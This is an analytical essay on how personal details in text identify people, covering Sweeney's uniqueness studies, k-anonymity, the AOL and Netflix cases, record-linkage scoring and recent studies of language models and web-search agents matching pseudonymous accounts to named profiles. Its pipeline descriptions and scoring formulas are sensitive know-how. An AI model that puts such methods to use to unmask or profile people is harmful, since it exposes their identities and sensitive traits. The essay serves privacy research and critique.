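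The people in these tests also reveal more than most. Staab and colleagues chose forums because people talk about themselves there. Du and colleagues took the 250 most active users they found, who averaged 857 posts in five months, and say that such people are more vulnerable than ordinary Reddit users. Synthetic mental-health patients also disclosed some attributes significantly more often than the patients in HOPE, a set of counselling transcripts. Even a short history can be revealing, since most PersonalReddit profiles were short and many had five comments or fewer.

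Du and colleagues reply that privacy should be judged by the worst case, and that an attack counts even if it works on only a small group. That is right for an attacker who scans a whole forum looking for anyone exposed. But the objection still holds for someone who wants to know their own risk, or for an attacker interested in one particular person, because the tests measure what a model can learn from people who have already said something revealing.

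The last doubt is that the models rely on stereotypes, which they certainly can do. Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 a few census facts about each of 1,000 New York residents, such as district, income and occupation, and asked it to guess another. When guessing sex, income or place of birth, it did better than always choosing the most common answer and nearly as well as software trained on about 100,000 records. Agencies have mostly chosen not to guard against this kind of group-based inference. Models also guess from very little information. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025), models that could visit Twitter profiles guessed users' demographics even for suspended accounts, where they could see only a name and a picture.

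Khan and colleagues tested the doubt more directly. Their system records which posts led to each guess, typically about 3% of a person's history. Deleting those posts lowered accuracy substantially more than deleting the same number at random. When they gave a model only the cited posts from the real Reddit users, it recovered age or sex in 51.9% of cases, compared with 7.5% from the same number of random posts. Random guessing would get sex right about half the time, so the model must have mostly declined to answer when the posts held no clue. Most of its correct answers therefore depended on particular things people had written.

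Stereotypes remain a problem for what the model says about everyone else. The tests score only facts that the text reveals or that users declared themselves, so confidently inventing anything else doesn't lower the model's score. *DAIQ* (2025) instead gives models questions that contain no clues about who wrote them, so the right response is to decline to guess. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) measures the unsupported conclusions that 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, draw about users. It warns against relying on a model's own account of how far its conclusions go beyond the evidence. Someone who profiles an entire forum would collect these inventions along with the real findings, and the people who least resemble the stereotype would be the most likely to be described wrongly.

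On the narrower point, disclosure control's prediction held up well. Fewer than 5% of Du and colleagues' Reddit users gave any explicit identifier, and such identifiers made up 0.2% of the facts that AutoProfiler extracted. It still found an average of 86 facts per user. Two team members judged nearly all of a sample of 1,000 facts correct, although they worked from the posts and did not know the users. About 44% of the facts could help identify someone, including background and location, and the rest were sensitive in other ways, such as health and family trouble. The team entered the inferred facts for the ten users with the most identifying profiles into LinkedIn's search filters. Each search left fewer than five candidates, and one left a single person.

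### Whether writers can tell what they give away

Writers must notice what a remark reveals before they can protect themselves. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, tested whether people do with 240 US adults. Each participant read four snippets from SynthPAI, each revealing one personal attribute, and rated how likely it was that a model could infer each of eight attributes.

On average, participants noticed 48% of the attributes that the snippets revealed. Random answers would have scored 40%, because two of the five possible answers counted as a yes. The 48% also slightly overstates their ability, because the score doesn't penalize false alarms, so a participant who answered "very likely" to everything would have scored 100%. Two thirds noticed when a snippet revealed a location, but only 21% noticed when it revealed an occupation. Only 8% noticed all four attributes. Frequent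 chatbot users did no better than the others, and neither age nor education made a measurable difference.

Wang and colleagues then told the participants which attribute each snippet revealed and asked them to rewrite it so that a model could no longer infer it. The rewrites worked in 28% of cases. ChatGPT, given the same information, succeeded in 50%. Rescriber, a tool that finds and hides personal details in messages to chatbots, succeeded in 24% of cases when it replaced those details with placeholders and in 12% when it replaced them with vaguer words. Both Rescriber figures cover only the 78% of snippets in which it found anything to hide.

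A rewrite worked only if it removed the clues that revealed the personal attribute. For a snippet that began "MBA felt right", one participant hid the attribute by changing "MBA" to "my degree". Another kept "MBA" and deleted a later mention of careers, which left the attribute exposed. ChatGPT turned Munich's Residenz, a palace said to have a royal ghost, into "a famous palace", but the executed monarch and the ornate halls still pointed to Munich. One participant hid the city by writing about a local ghost story and an executed man.

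The team also sorted 124 rewrites by method. Because they chose about equal numbers of successes and failures, the success rates can be compared with each other but not with the 28%. Paraphrasing was the most common method and worked least often, at 37%. Leaving words out worked in 63% of cases, and replacing a detail with a more general one worked in 67%. Adding ambiguity worked in 71%, though only 14 rewrites used it.

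Some of these leaks may not have been failures of the rewriting. In one snippet, the writer took up photography after "countless travel snaps by my wife". Rescriber changed "my wife" to "a family member", and ChatGPT still concluded that the writer was married, reasoning that people with families are often of marrying age. The study counted this as a leak because the fictional writer does have a wife. But the new sentence could equally describe a single person whose brother likes taking photos, so ChatGPT's answer came from general assumptions about people.

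## Uniqueness: how few details single out one person

The people who rewrote snippets for Wang and colleagues had to hide one fact at a time, but identification usually depends on several facts together. Disclosure-control researchers call someone unique on a set of details if nobody else shares all of them, and since the 1990s they have tried to measure how common such people are.

### The governor's hospital record

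In the 1990s the Group Insurance Commission, which bought health insurance for Massachusetts state employees, held nearly a hundred items on each medical visit by about 135,000 employees and relatives. Believing the data were anonymous, it gave a copy to researchers and sold another to industry. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, looked for the governor's record in the data. For $20 she bought the voter list for Cambridge, where he lived, which gave each voter's name, address, ZIP code (the US postcode), birth date and sex. *k-Anonymity* (Sweeney, 2002) reports that six voters had the governor's birth date, three of them were men, and only one of those lived in his ZIP code. The insurance data also included these three details, so she could find his record and read his diagnoses and prescriptions.

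Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, used 1990 census counts to estimate that ZIP code, sex and date of birth could single out 216 million of 248 million Americans, or 87%. With the town in place of the ZIP code, the share was 53%, and with the county it was 18%. The ZIP code share is so high because there are far more possible combinations than people. In Cambridge, five ZIP codes, two sexes and a century of birth dates make 365,000 combinations, and the voter list had only 54,805 people.

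The widely cited 87% is probably too high. *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* (Golle, 2006) repeated the calculation and got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. Golle could not explain the gap because Sweeney's paper did not describe its method in enough detail, but suspected that the 1990 census gave ages by ZIP code only in broad bands. A rough calculation on mathematician John D. Cook's blog supports the lower figure. Two sexes and 78 years of birthdays make 56,940 combinations. If each is equally likely, about 64% of the people in an average ZIP code of about 25,000 are unique.

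Golle assumed that births fall evenly across the year. If n people in a ZIP code share a sex and a birth year, the chance that any given one of them shares a birthday with nobody else in the group is (364/365)ⁿ⁻¹. For 100 people that is 76%. For the 1,000 or so men aged 20 in the governor's ZIP code, which is full of students, it is 6%.

Coarsening the birth date greatly reduces uniqueness. Golle found that 4.2% of Americans were unique when the date included only the month and year, and 0.2% when it included only the year.

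### What the critics changed

The epidemiologist Barth-Jones (2012) pointed out in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* that the voter list covered only about 55% of Cambridge's 99,000 residents. The governor was the only man on the list with his birth date and ZIP code, but an unregistered man might have shared them. Barth-Jones counted 174 men aged 50 in that ZIP code in the 2000 census. By the formula above, the chance that none of the others had the governor's birthday is 62%. With 150 men it is 66%, so by this estimate the match had about a one in three chance of being wrong.

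That calculation overstates the doubt, because the list had already ruled out every other registered man. Barth-Jones estimates that about 35% of Cambridge's adults were unregistered. If that was also true of men aged 50, about 61 of the 174 were missing from the list, and the chance that none of them shared the governor's birthday is about 85%. Barth-Jones is right that the story usually leaves out the remaining uncertainty.

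He also argues that nobody needed the voter list to find the governor's record. The governor had collapsed in front of television cameras at a graduation ceremony on 18 May 1996, and newspapers reported his hospital, his tests, his diagnosis of influenza and his discharge the next day. Anyone with the insurance file could have recognised his record from those details, and as a state employee he was very likely to be in the file.

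So the governor's identification was right, but it is poor evidence about ordinary patients, whose hospital stays don't make the news. US health-privacy rules have also changed. Since 2003, hospitals that use the standard method for removing identifiers must shorten birth dates to the year and, for most areas, ZIP codes to the first three digits. Under those rules, the governor would have been one of about 7,300 men. In a 2011 government test, a team with commercial data correctly matched two of about 15,000 records treated this way.

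Where people do publish the three details, incomplete registers are less of an obstacle than Barth-Jones suggests, because they reduce the number of people an attacker can name much more than the accuracy of those names. In 2013 Sweeney's team studied 1,130 volunteers in the Personal Genome Project, which posts their DNA and health information online. According to Schneier on Security's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013), about 579 had given their ZIP code, birth date and sex, and the team named 241 of them, or 42%, using voter rolls and other public records. The project confirmed that 97% of the names were right if nicknames counted, and *How unique am I?*, from Sweeney's own Data Privacy Lab, gives a range of 84–97%.

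A news story identified the governor beyond doubt. This makes language models more of a concern, because a web-search agent can look for news stories about everyone.

### Unique in a sample, unique in the population

Barth-Jones's objection applies to any incomplete file. A person is unique in a sample if nobody else in the released records shares their quasi-identifiers, and unique in the population if nobody else in the population does. Sample uniqueness is easy to check, but reidentification risk depends on population uniqueness unless the intruder knows that the target is in the sample.

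Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, give the example of an insurer with 100,000 customers in California that publishes 1,000 records without names. An employer finds exactly one record that matches an employee's sex, birth date, ZIP code and breast cancer diagnosis, which the employee has disclosed. The insurer replies that the record could belong to one of its 99,000 other customers.

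That reply is more likely to be right when the details are rare. If a share p of people have them, the chance that a person who has them is the only one in a population of n is (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Suppose n is 100,000 and the details fit one customer in 100,000 on average. The employee then has a 37% chance of being the only one who fits. The match has a 63% chance of being right, because an intruder who picks one of two or three people who fit will sometimes pick the right one. If the details fit one in a million, the chances rise to 90% and 95%.

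The intruder doesn't usually know p. Rocher and colleagues estimate it from the incomplete file itself, by learning how common each value is and how strongly the attributes go together. They tested the method on US census files, learning from 1% of the records. Of the people it gave more than a 95% chance of being unique, 5.3% were not unique. An intruder could keep the matches that are probably right and discard the rest, so the insurer's missing records don't cast doubt on every match. For the governor, Rocher and colleagues put the chance of uniqueness at 58% and the chance that the match was right at 77%, without using what the voter list had ruled out. If the file had also recorded that he had five children, the chance that the match was right would have been 99.8%.

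"Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models" (Rocher et al., 2019) is best known for its finding that 15 demographic attributes would correctly reidentify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset. The figure is a model's estimate for people in Massachusetts, and no one was actually identified to produce it. It also assumes that the intruder knows all 15 attributes correctly. Someone who has read years of a person's forum posts might know that much, though few neighbours would.

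### Places and times

Demographic details are few and change slowly, but a record of someone's movements contains hundreds of details, and very few of them are needed to single a person out. In *Unique in the Crowd*, de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues (2013) studied fifteen months of phone records for 1.5 million people, with locations accurate to the hour and the nearest antenna. Four points, each a place and an hour, were enough to single out 95% of them. In Shenzhen, *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* found that four points singled out nearly 75% of people and that adding more points never raised the share much above 80%.

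Khaled El Emam, a specialist in de-identifying health data, argued that such numbers are high only because the datasets are small, and estimated that four points would single out only about 1% of people in a dataset of some 20 million. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, tested the argument on three months of records for a million people. They showed that his method always gives the lowest risk consistent with the sample, because it assumes that everyone who is not unique matches exactly one other person. From a sample of 200,000 people, it predicted that two points would single out 30% of the million, but the true share was about 70%.

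Their model estimates that four points would single out 93% of people in a population of 60 million. That figure is an extrapolation. The proven minimum is 22%, rising to 87% with a fifth point. El Emam was right that people are harder to single out in larger populations, but he overestimated how quickly the risk falls as the population grows.

Forum users also reveal where they were and when. A complaint about a train cancelled on a particular morning gives one place and time, and a photo from a half-marathon gives another.

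### k-anonymity

One remedy for uniqueness is k-anonymity, which Sweeney defines as having at least k rows for each combination of quasi-identifiers in the data. Publishers usually reach it by making values less specific and deleting any rows whose combination still appears fewer than k times.

The invented clinic table below has six patients. The clinic releases only the last two columns.

| Patient | Original details | Released details | Diagnosis |
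|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Woman, 4 March 1981, LS6 | Woman, 1980s, LS | Asthma |
| 2 | Woman, 19 November 1984, LS2 | Woman, 1980s, LS | Diabetes |
| 3 | Woman, 2 July 1988, LS6 | Woman, 1980s, LS | Migraine |
| 4 | Man, 30 January 1972, LS8 | Man, 1970s, LS | Depression |
| 5 | Man, 11 May 1975, LS2 | Man, 1970s, LS | Depression |
| 6 | Man, 8 October 1979, LS8 | Man, 1970s, LS | Depression |

Before coarsening, all six rows are unique. Afterwards each combination appears three times, so the table is 3-anonymous. A colleague who knows that patient 2 went to the clinic, and knows her birthday and postcode, finds three rows with three different diagnoses and can only guess which is hers. A colleague who knows the same facts about patient 5 also finds three rows, but all three list depression, so the colleague learns his diagnosis without knowing which row is his.

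The table prevents identity disclosure but allows attribute disclosure. This is not rare. Sweeney's example of a 2-anonymous table has 11 rows in five groups, and in two of the groups everyone has the same medical problem. Later versions of k-anonymity also require varied values in the sensitive column.

The weakness that matters more for text is Sweeney's assumption that data holders can tell which of their attributes also appear in outside sources. Sweeney warns that people may be easier to identify if data holders misjudge this. A clinic with six columns of data can at least check each one, but a forum post has no columns, and anything in it might appear somewhere else.

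### Counting in bits

Bits give a common scale for different kinds of details. A detail that fits a share p of people carries −log₂ p bits, so each bit halves the number of people who could be meant. John D. Cook's *Quantifying the information content of personal data* (2017) uses the example of tongue-rolling. If 75% of people can do it, learning that someone can gives 0.415 bits, while learning that someone can't gives 2 bits because it is rarer.

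Eight billion is a little less than 2³³, so it takes at least about 33 bits of information to single out one person among everyone alive. With exactly 33 bits, though, about one other person on average still matches by coincidence. With 37 bits, that average falls to about 0.06.

Singling out one person in the United States takes between 28 and 29 bits of information. John D. Cook's *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* adds up ZIP code (13.8 bits), sex (1 bit) and birth date to get 29.7 bits. That is only slightly more than needed, which fits Golle's finding that more than a third of Americans share all three details with somebody else.

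Bits also come from details that people don't usually think of as personal. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, measured about 10.5 bits in the line of text a web browser sends to identify itself to websites, so only about one user in 1,500 has the same line.

Over a few months, an invented member of a gardening forum mentions that she lives in New Zealand, works as a vet, is a woman, is 38 and keeps a horse. Only the populations of New Zealand and the world in this table are real.

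| Detail | Bits, counted separately | Bits, given the details above it | People who still fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in New Zealand | 10.6 | 10.6 | 5,300,000 |
| Works as a vet | 12.0 | 10.4 | 4,000 |
| Is a woman | 1.0 | 0.4 | 3,000 |
| Is 38 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 100 |
| Keeps a horse | 6.6 | 2.3 | 20 |
| Total | 36.3 | 28.6 | |

The first column gives the bits for each detail as if the details were unrelated, comparing vets, horse owners and each other group with the whole world population. The total is above 33 bits, which seems more than enough to make her unique.

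But the details overlap. If three quarters of New Zealand's vets are women, learning that this vet is a woman rules out only a quarter of them. Vets are also more likely than people in general to be 38, because they are adults of working age, and more likely to keep horses. Counting only what each detail adds to those already known gives a total of 28.6 bits, which leaves twenty women who fit.

Details that rarely occur together narrow the search for a person more than details that often do. For example, an allergy to horses might help identify a vet more than it would anyone else.

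If she also names her town, and only one of the 20 remaining people lives there, she is unique after six remarks that even a careful person would make without a second thought. According to a note on the website Low Entropy, entropy (the average number of bits) is a poor basis for privacy analysis, as is any other single statistic. An average hides the people with rare details, who are the easiest to find.

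### The AOL search logs

In August 2006 the internet company AOL published, for academic researchers, about 20 million searches that some 658,000 of its users had typed over three months. AOL had pseudonymized the searches by replacing each user's name with a number. This was the first well-known case of plain text revealing a person's identity.

*A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749* (Barbaro and Zeller, 2006) describes how two *New York Times* reporters identified an AOL user from her search queries. She had searched for landscapers in a small Georgia town, house sales in a named housing development and several people with the same surname. The reporters followed these clues to a 62-year-old widow, who confirmed that the searches were hers. No single query named her, but the town, development and surname together were enough to identify her. The reporters combined these details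 themselves, which a language model can now do.

The reporters identified her correctly, but her searches gave a misleading picture of her life. She had looked up hand tremors, bipolar disorder and the effects of nicotine, so a reader might have concluded that she was ill and smoked. She told the reporters that she often researched her friends' ailments to reassure them. Correctly identifying someone can make a false inference worse by attaching it to a real person.

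EFF's *Request for Investigation and Complaint for Injunctive Relief*, sent to the US Federal Trade Commission that month, reported searches that looked like Social Security numbers from 106 users, phone numbers from 3,739 and street addresses from 4,099. A filter for these more obvious identifiers would have flagged at most 7,944 people, about 1.2% of those in the file. None of the searches that Barbaro and Zeller quote would have triggered it. A filter for personal names would have removed the surname, a strong clue, but left the town and the development.

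AOL said it had supplied no personally identifiable data with the records, though the searches themselves might include some. The San Mateo Daily Journal reported that AOL's chief technology officer left and that the company fired two other employees.

In a later essay, EFF argued that almost any kind of fact can help to identify someone, including film ratings, and that it is doubtful whether facts can be sorted into identifying and non-identifying ones. Disclosure-control research predicts that lists of forbidden fields can work for a table, because the publisher knows every column and can coarsen the dangerous ones, as the US health rules do. Such lists should fail on ordinary writing, where the identifying combination may be a job, a horse and a cancelled train. Removing names, dates and addresses takes away many bits of identifying information, but a long enough history contains more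 than any list covers.

The quasi-identifiers in a table are mostly correct, but a reader of text often has to infer them, which works in the writer's favour. If a model infers five details about a writer and each has an independent 85% chance of being right, all five are right only 44% of the time. An attacker who rules out everyone who doesn't fit all five would then miss the writer more often than not. The attacker would do better to treat each detail as evidence that makes some candidates more likely than others.

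## Linkage: matching an unnamed account to a named one

Linkage is deciding whether two records describe the same person. Statisticians were doing this with unreliable details long before language models began to guess them. For example, an agency may want to match a census record to a hospital record when the two files share no identity number and both contain misspelt names, old addresses and blank fields. An attacker who tries to match a pseudonymous account to a named profile has the same task with worse data.

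### Adding up the evidence

*(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020), a review of the field, describes the method in Fellegi and Sunter's *A Theory for Record Linkage* (1969) as the most widely used. The method compares two records item by item and classifies the pair as a link, a non-link, or, when the evidence is insufficient, a possible link. Of all the rules that meet the error rates an agency has chosen to accept, Fellegi and Sunter's leaves the fewest pairs undecided.

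For each item, the method needs two probabilities. The first, m, is the chance of a given result if the records belong to the same person. The second, u, is the chance of that result if they belong to different people. Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to linkage software from the UK Ministry of Justice, uses birth dates as an example. Two records of one person show the same date about 98% of the time, and mistakes on forms account for the rest. Records of two different people, in a population with ages spread over 30 years, show the same date about 0.01% of the time. Agreement on a birth date is therefore about 9,800 times as likely for a true match as for a false one.

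Taking logarithms lets the software add these ratios instead of multiplying them. If λ is the share of all pairs that match, the total weight M is

M = log₂(λ ÷ (1 − λ)) + log₂(m₁ ÷ u₁) + log₂(m₂ ÷ u₂) + …

and the probability of a match is 2ᴹ ÷ (1 + 2ᴹ). In Splink's worked example, about one pair in a hundred matches, so the total starts well below zero.

| Evidence | Weight | Running total | Probability of a match |
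|---|---|---|---|
| Before any comparison | −6.67 | −6.67 | 1% |
| Forename | +4.74 | −1.93 | 21% |
| Surname | +6.49 | +4.56 | 96% |
| Birth date | −1.97 | +2.59 | 86% |
| City | −1.12 | +1.47 | 73% |
| Email address | +8.00 | +9.47 | 99.9% |

The birth date and the city count against the match, but the email address outweighs them. The software then compares the total with two thresholds, linking pairs above the upper one and rejecting pairs below the lower one.

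Agreement on a rare value counts for more than agreement on a common one. Fellegi's *Tutorial on the Fellegi-Sunter Model for Record Linkage* gives the weight for agreeing on a value as roughly log(1/p), where p is the share of people who have it. In base 2, this is the number of bits of information the value carries. If one person in a hundred is called Smith, a shared "Smith" adds 6.6 bits to the total, while a shared surname held by one person in 100,000 adds 16.6. In an example from Splink's *Term-Frequency Adjustments*, a shared first name normally adds about 6, but more for Portia and less for Jack.

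Winkler (2000), in *Frequency-Based Matching in Fellegi-Sunter Model of Record Linkage*, compared two versions of matching software on two files of 20,000 Los Angeles records. The version that treated all names alike found 12,455 matches, and the version that gave rare names more weight found 13,136. Winkler set the threshold to keep false matches below 1%, but had to judge that rate subjectively because nobody knew the true matches. Neither version did well on files from St Louis with many missing phone numbers and wrong ages.

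Adding the weights is correct only if the items are independent, and Splink's guide notes that names often aren't. "Mohammed Khan" is a fairly common full name, so counting "Mohammed" and "Khan" as two separate coincidences overstates the evidence, as does counting a vet's job and horse separately.

Even so, the method is very useful to an attacker whose details are guesses. Suppose the attacker again has five independent guesses about a writer, each 85% likely to be right, and one person in 1,000 shares each detail. A candidate who fits a detail gains log₂(0.85 ÷ 0.001), or 9.7, in weight, and one who doesn't loses 2.7. Among 89,000 accounts, each candidate starts at −16.4, so one who fits three details and misses two ends at about 7.3, a probability above 99%. There is a 97% chance that at least three of the five guesses are right.

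### The Netflix ratings

In October 2006 Netflix published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 unnamed subscribers and offered $1 million for a better recommendation system. It assured customers on its website that even people who knew all their own ratings and their dates probably couldn't reliably identify their records, because the file covered only a sample of subscribers and Netflix had altered some of the data.

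Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets*, showed that an attacker could find someone in a set of anonymized film ratings by knowing only a few films the person had watched, roughly what they thought of them, and roughly when they watched them. None of these facts is a quasi-identifier in the usual sense, because all but the rarest films have ratings from hundreds of subscribers. A publisher also can't tell in advance which films an attacker will know about.

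The attack gives every record in the file a score:

score = Σ (1 ÷ log n) × (e^(−stars apart ÷ 1.5) + e^(−days apart ÷ 30))

The sum runs over the films the attacker knows about, and n is the number of subscribers who rated each film. Each term in the second bracket is 1 for a perfect fit. The rating term falls to 0.51 if the rating is one star off, and the date term falls to 0.63 if the date is two weeks off. A film the candidate never rated adds nothing to the sum. A film with 100 ratings counts 2.5 times as much as one with 100,000. Fellegi and Sunter's weights would favor rare films more strongly, with a ratio of more than five. Narayanan and Shmatikov chose the constants 1.5 and 30 because they worked best in experiments.

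The highest score alone proves little, since some record always comes first. The attack therefore also measures the gap between the best and second-best scores, in standard deviations of all the scores, and reports no match if the gap is below 1.5. This matters because Netflix had published records for only about one subscriber in eight, so the person might not be in the file. When Narayanan and Shmatikov deleted the target's record and ran the attack again, it usually reported no match.

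The attack tolerates mistakes partly because it adds up evidence, so a wrong film removes only that film's contribution to the score. It also tolerates them because people's viewing habits differ so much. For most subscribers, nobody else's list of films overlapped theirs by more than half. Suppose a stranger's record agrees with the target's on one film in ten. The chance that it agrees on eight films picked at random is one in 100 million, so among 480,189 such strangers, the expected number who match on all eight is about 0.005. The true record can therefore lose a few points to errors and still be far ahead.

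An attacker who knew eight ratings, two of them possibly wrong, with dates up to 14 days off, could single out 99% of the records. Two ratings with dates accurate to three days were enough for 68%. For the other 32%, those two ratings reduced the uncertainty from 19 bits to about 3, equivalent to choosing among eight people. Without dates, an attacker who knew six films out of eight correctly could single out 84% of subscribers, provided the films were outside the 500 most popular.

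In these tests the attacker's clues came from the Netflix records themselves, with errors added. The results therefore measure how distinctive each record is, but not how well someone's public remarks about films match their private ratings. Narayanan and Shmatikov tried matching public ratings to Netflix records for only a few dozen users of the film site IMDb, whose terms restricted automated collection. They found two matches, with gaps of 28 and 15 standard deviations. For nearly all the others, the gap was 2 or less. Nobody confirmed the two identities, although gaps that large are hard to explain by chance. One of the matched records included strong opinions about political and religious films that the user had not rated in public.

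An agent can now run this attack without the hand-built score. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 pools of 1,000 Netflix records and plain-language instructions to compare films, ratings and dates. With clues about eight films, both agents and the 2008 method found at least 97% of targets. With clues about only two, GPT-5 found 79%, the 2008 method 56–60% and Claude 4.5 53%. Claude 4.5 often missed targets because it did not choose among several plausible candidates, whereas GPT-5 used small differences in dates and ratings to pick one.

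Based on the Netflix attack, disclosure control predicts that two collections of data can be linked if they overlap in enough small facts, even without a direct identifier or any particular quasi-identifier. Forum posts overlap this way with professional profiles and with other forum posts. Yet for years most pseudonymous writers were safe from the attack, because it only worked on facts in a table, and a skilled person needed hours to put years of comments into one.

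### What a language model replaces

Lermen and colleagues kept the outline of the Netflix attack and put language models into each of its four stages.

| Stage | Netflix attack | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Extract | Ratings and dates arrive as a table | A model reads someone's posts and summarises the identifying facts |
| Search | A score ranks every record | Software finds the profiles whose summaries are closest in meaning |
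| Reason | The record with the highest score is the answer | A model reads a shortlist and picks one candidate, and in most tests a stronger model then checks the pair |
| Calibrate | The gap to the second-best score decides whether to answer | The model's stated confidence, or a contest between proposed matches, decides |

The extract stage removes the need for structured data. A model can record that someone keeps bees, works in aerospace and left Ohio, even if no one defined those fields in advance.

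The search stage uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. Comparing two lists takes so little compute that a computer can do it for millions of profiles. Statistical agencies have an equivalent called blocking. Winkler's two Los Angeles files had 400 million possible pairs, so the software compared only the 249,000 that shared a census block and the first letter of the surname. More than 70% of the true matches were in that group, and the rest were lost. Embedding search also loses true matches. In one of Lermen and colleagues' tests, the right profile came first about 60% of the time and was among the top 15 about 80% of the time, and no later stage could recover the remaining fifth.

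The reasoning stage can use evidence that a fixed score ignores. In an invented example, an unnamed reviewer rates a film 7 out of 10 and praises an actor's rooftop fight among neon signs. Candidate A rated the film 8 and praised its visuals. Candidate B rated it 6 and mentioned the same actor, the rooftop and the neon. The two candidates' ratings are equally close to the reviewer's, but a model picks B because two strangers are unlikely to share all three remarks by chance. This follows the principle of rare agreements, but without measured frequencies for the remarks.

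For calibration, a model can rate its confidence in each match. Alternatively, in a tournament, a model compares two proposed matches at a time and picks the more plausible one. A rating system like those used in chess then turns the results into a ranking. A tournament needs thousands of targets, so it doesn't suit someone looking for one person.

### The experiments

The main test across two sites used 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from their Hacker News accounts. A model removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the Hacker News accounts. The attack then had to find each person's account among about 89,000.

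The second test used 5,000 Reddit users with at least three years of comments. The team split each user's history in two and discarded a year in the middle so that the halves wouldn't cover the same news. The attack then had to match each earlier half to the later one among 10,000 candidates, 5,000 of them distractors. The table shows recall in both tests.

| Method | LinkedIn to Hacker News, 90% precision | LinkedIn to Hacker News, 99% precision | Reddit histories, 90% precision | Reddit histories, 99% precision |
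|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix-style attack | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Embedding search only | 26.3% | 4.4% | 38.3% | 16.0% |
| Full system | 54.2% | 45.1% | 67.3% | 38.4% |

At 99% precision, the full system correctly matched about 445 of the 987 LinkedIn profiles and got four or five wrong, while the Netflix-style attack correctly matched one. Embeddings alone produce good shortlists but are a poor guide to whether a match is certain, so their recall on LinkedIn falls from 26.3% to 4.4% at the stricter threshold.

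The 0.1% figure somewhat overstates the older method's weakness, because the two methods received different facts. For the Netflix-style attack, a model sorted each Hacker News history into 332 categories, such as programming languages, cities and employers, while the new system received free-form summaries. Even with a language model filling in the categories, the older method was limited by its fixed list, which could not include every detail that might identify someone.

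Film discussions on Reddit allow a closer comparison of the new system with the Netflix-style attack. The team took 9,781 people who had posted in 2024 in both Reddit's largest film forum and at least one of five smaller ones, and tried to match each person's posts in the large forum to their posts in the smaller ones. Both methods used film titles, ratings and dates extracted by a model, although the published illustration shows the new system also comparing remarks about actors and scenes. At 99% precision, recall was 2.8% for the new system and 0% for the Netflix-style attack. Recall depended heavily on how many films a person had mentioned in both places.

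| Films mentioned in both places | People | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| 2–4 | 3,693 | 8.4% | 2.5% |
| 5–9 | 1,118 | 23.2% | 7.1% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% | 17.0% |

The rise from 3.1% to 48.1% is what the linkage theory predicts, since each shared film adds weight. Both rates are far below the 99% of subscribers that eight ratings singled out in 2008, in a file 49 times larger. Part of the gap arises because Reddit users seldom give a film a number, so a model has to guess the rating from the tone, and because people may discuss a film for weeks. The Netflix test also gave the attacker clues copied from the target's own record, while the Reddit clues and record were separate pieces of writing. The Reddit figures are therefore a better guide to what happens when someone talks about the same hobby under two names.

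All these tests gave the attack a list of candidates. Lermen and colleagues also tested a web-search agent that had no list and had to search the open web, using cleaned summaries of 338 Hacker News users. It correctly named 226 users (67%) and named the wrong person for 25, a precision of 90%. On Reddit, the agent correctly named 13 of 25 academics and gave five wrong names. It also correctly named 9 of 36 people who had posted in a careers forum and gave one wrong name. Many of the careers posts discussed software engineering without mentioning an employer or a project, so the agent had less to search for.

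Ko and colleagues gave a web-search agent a harder kind of text, the AOL search logs from 2006. They removed histories in which people had searched for their own names, then chose 40 in which people had repeatedly searched for the same places, jobs or unusual interests. The agent proposed identities for ten that the team could corroborate from public records, without asking the people themselves. They also gave the agent 30 ChatGPT conversations with names, email addresses and file paths masked. It correctly named one person, which the team could check because that person belonged to a group of at most 12 possible users. For most of the other conversations, the agent could narrow the search only to a broad group.

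### Accounts that were never hidden

The people in Lermen and colleagues' tests were unusual, because researchers can score an attack only if they know the correct match. The Hacker News users had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, so they had no reason to be careful in their comments. The researchers removed details that would directly identify them but left in their universities, local cafés and colleagues' names. Someone trying to stay anonymous would probably have left out some of those too. In the Reddit test, each pair of histories came from splitting one account, so both halves had the same habits and favourite forums. People who open a second account to discuss a divorce or an employer may write about nothing else there.

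Some of the Hacker News and Reddit posts may also have been in the models' training data. Lermen and colleagues doubt that this explains the results, since LinkedIn profiles are probably not in that data and more reasoning improved the matches.

They accept that recall would probably be lower for ordinary accounts, but they argue that the rate of false matches should carry over, because an attacker who abstains when unsure has no reason to make more wrong guesses about an average profile than about a test profile. They conclude that when an attacker names someone, the name is likely to be right in any setting.

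The conclusion does not follow from the argument even if wrong guesses stay equally common. Suppose an attacker runs the attack on 1,000 accounts and always makes five wrong guesses.

| Recall | Right | Wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 450 | 5 | 99% |
| 4.5% | 45 | 5 | 90% |
| 0.5% | 5 | 5 | 50% |

Precision depends on the numbers of both right and wrong guesses, so if ordinary accounts are much harder to match, a larger share of the names will be wrong. To keep precision at 99%, wrong guesses would have to fall by the same proportion as right ones.

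There is some evidence that error rates do fall. On the careers forum, where posts revealed least, the agent abstained on 26 of 36 people and gave one wrong name. That is an error rate of 3% of targets, compared with 7% on Hacker News. But among the academics, the agent was wrong about 5 of 25, or 20%, perhaps because people in the same field resemble each other. The groups are small, but the results don't suggest a fixed error rate that an attacker could rely on.

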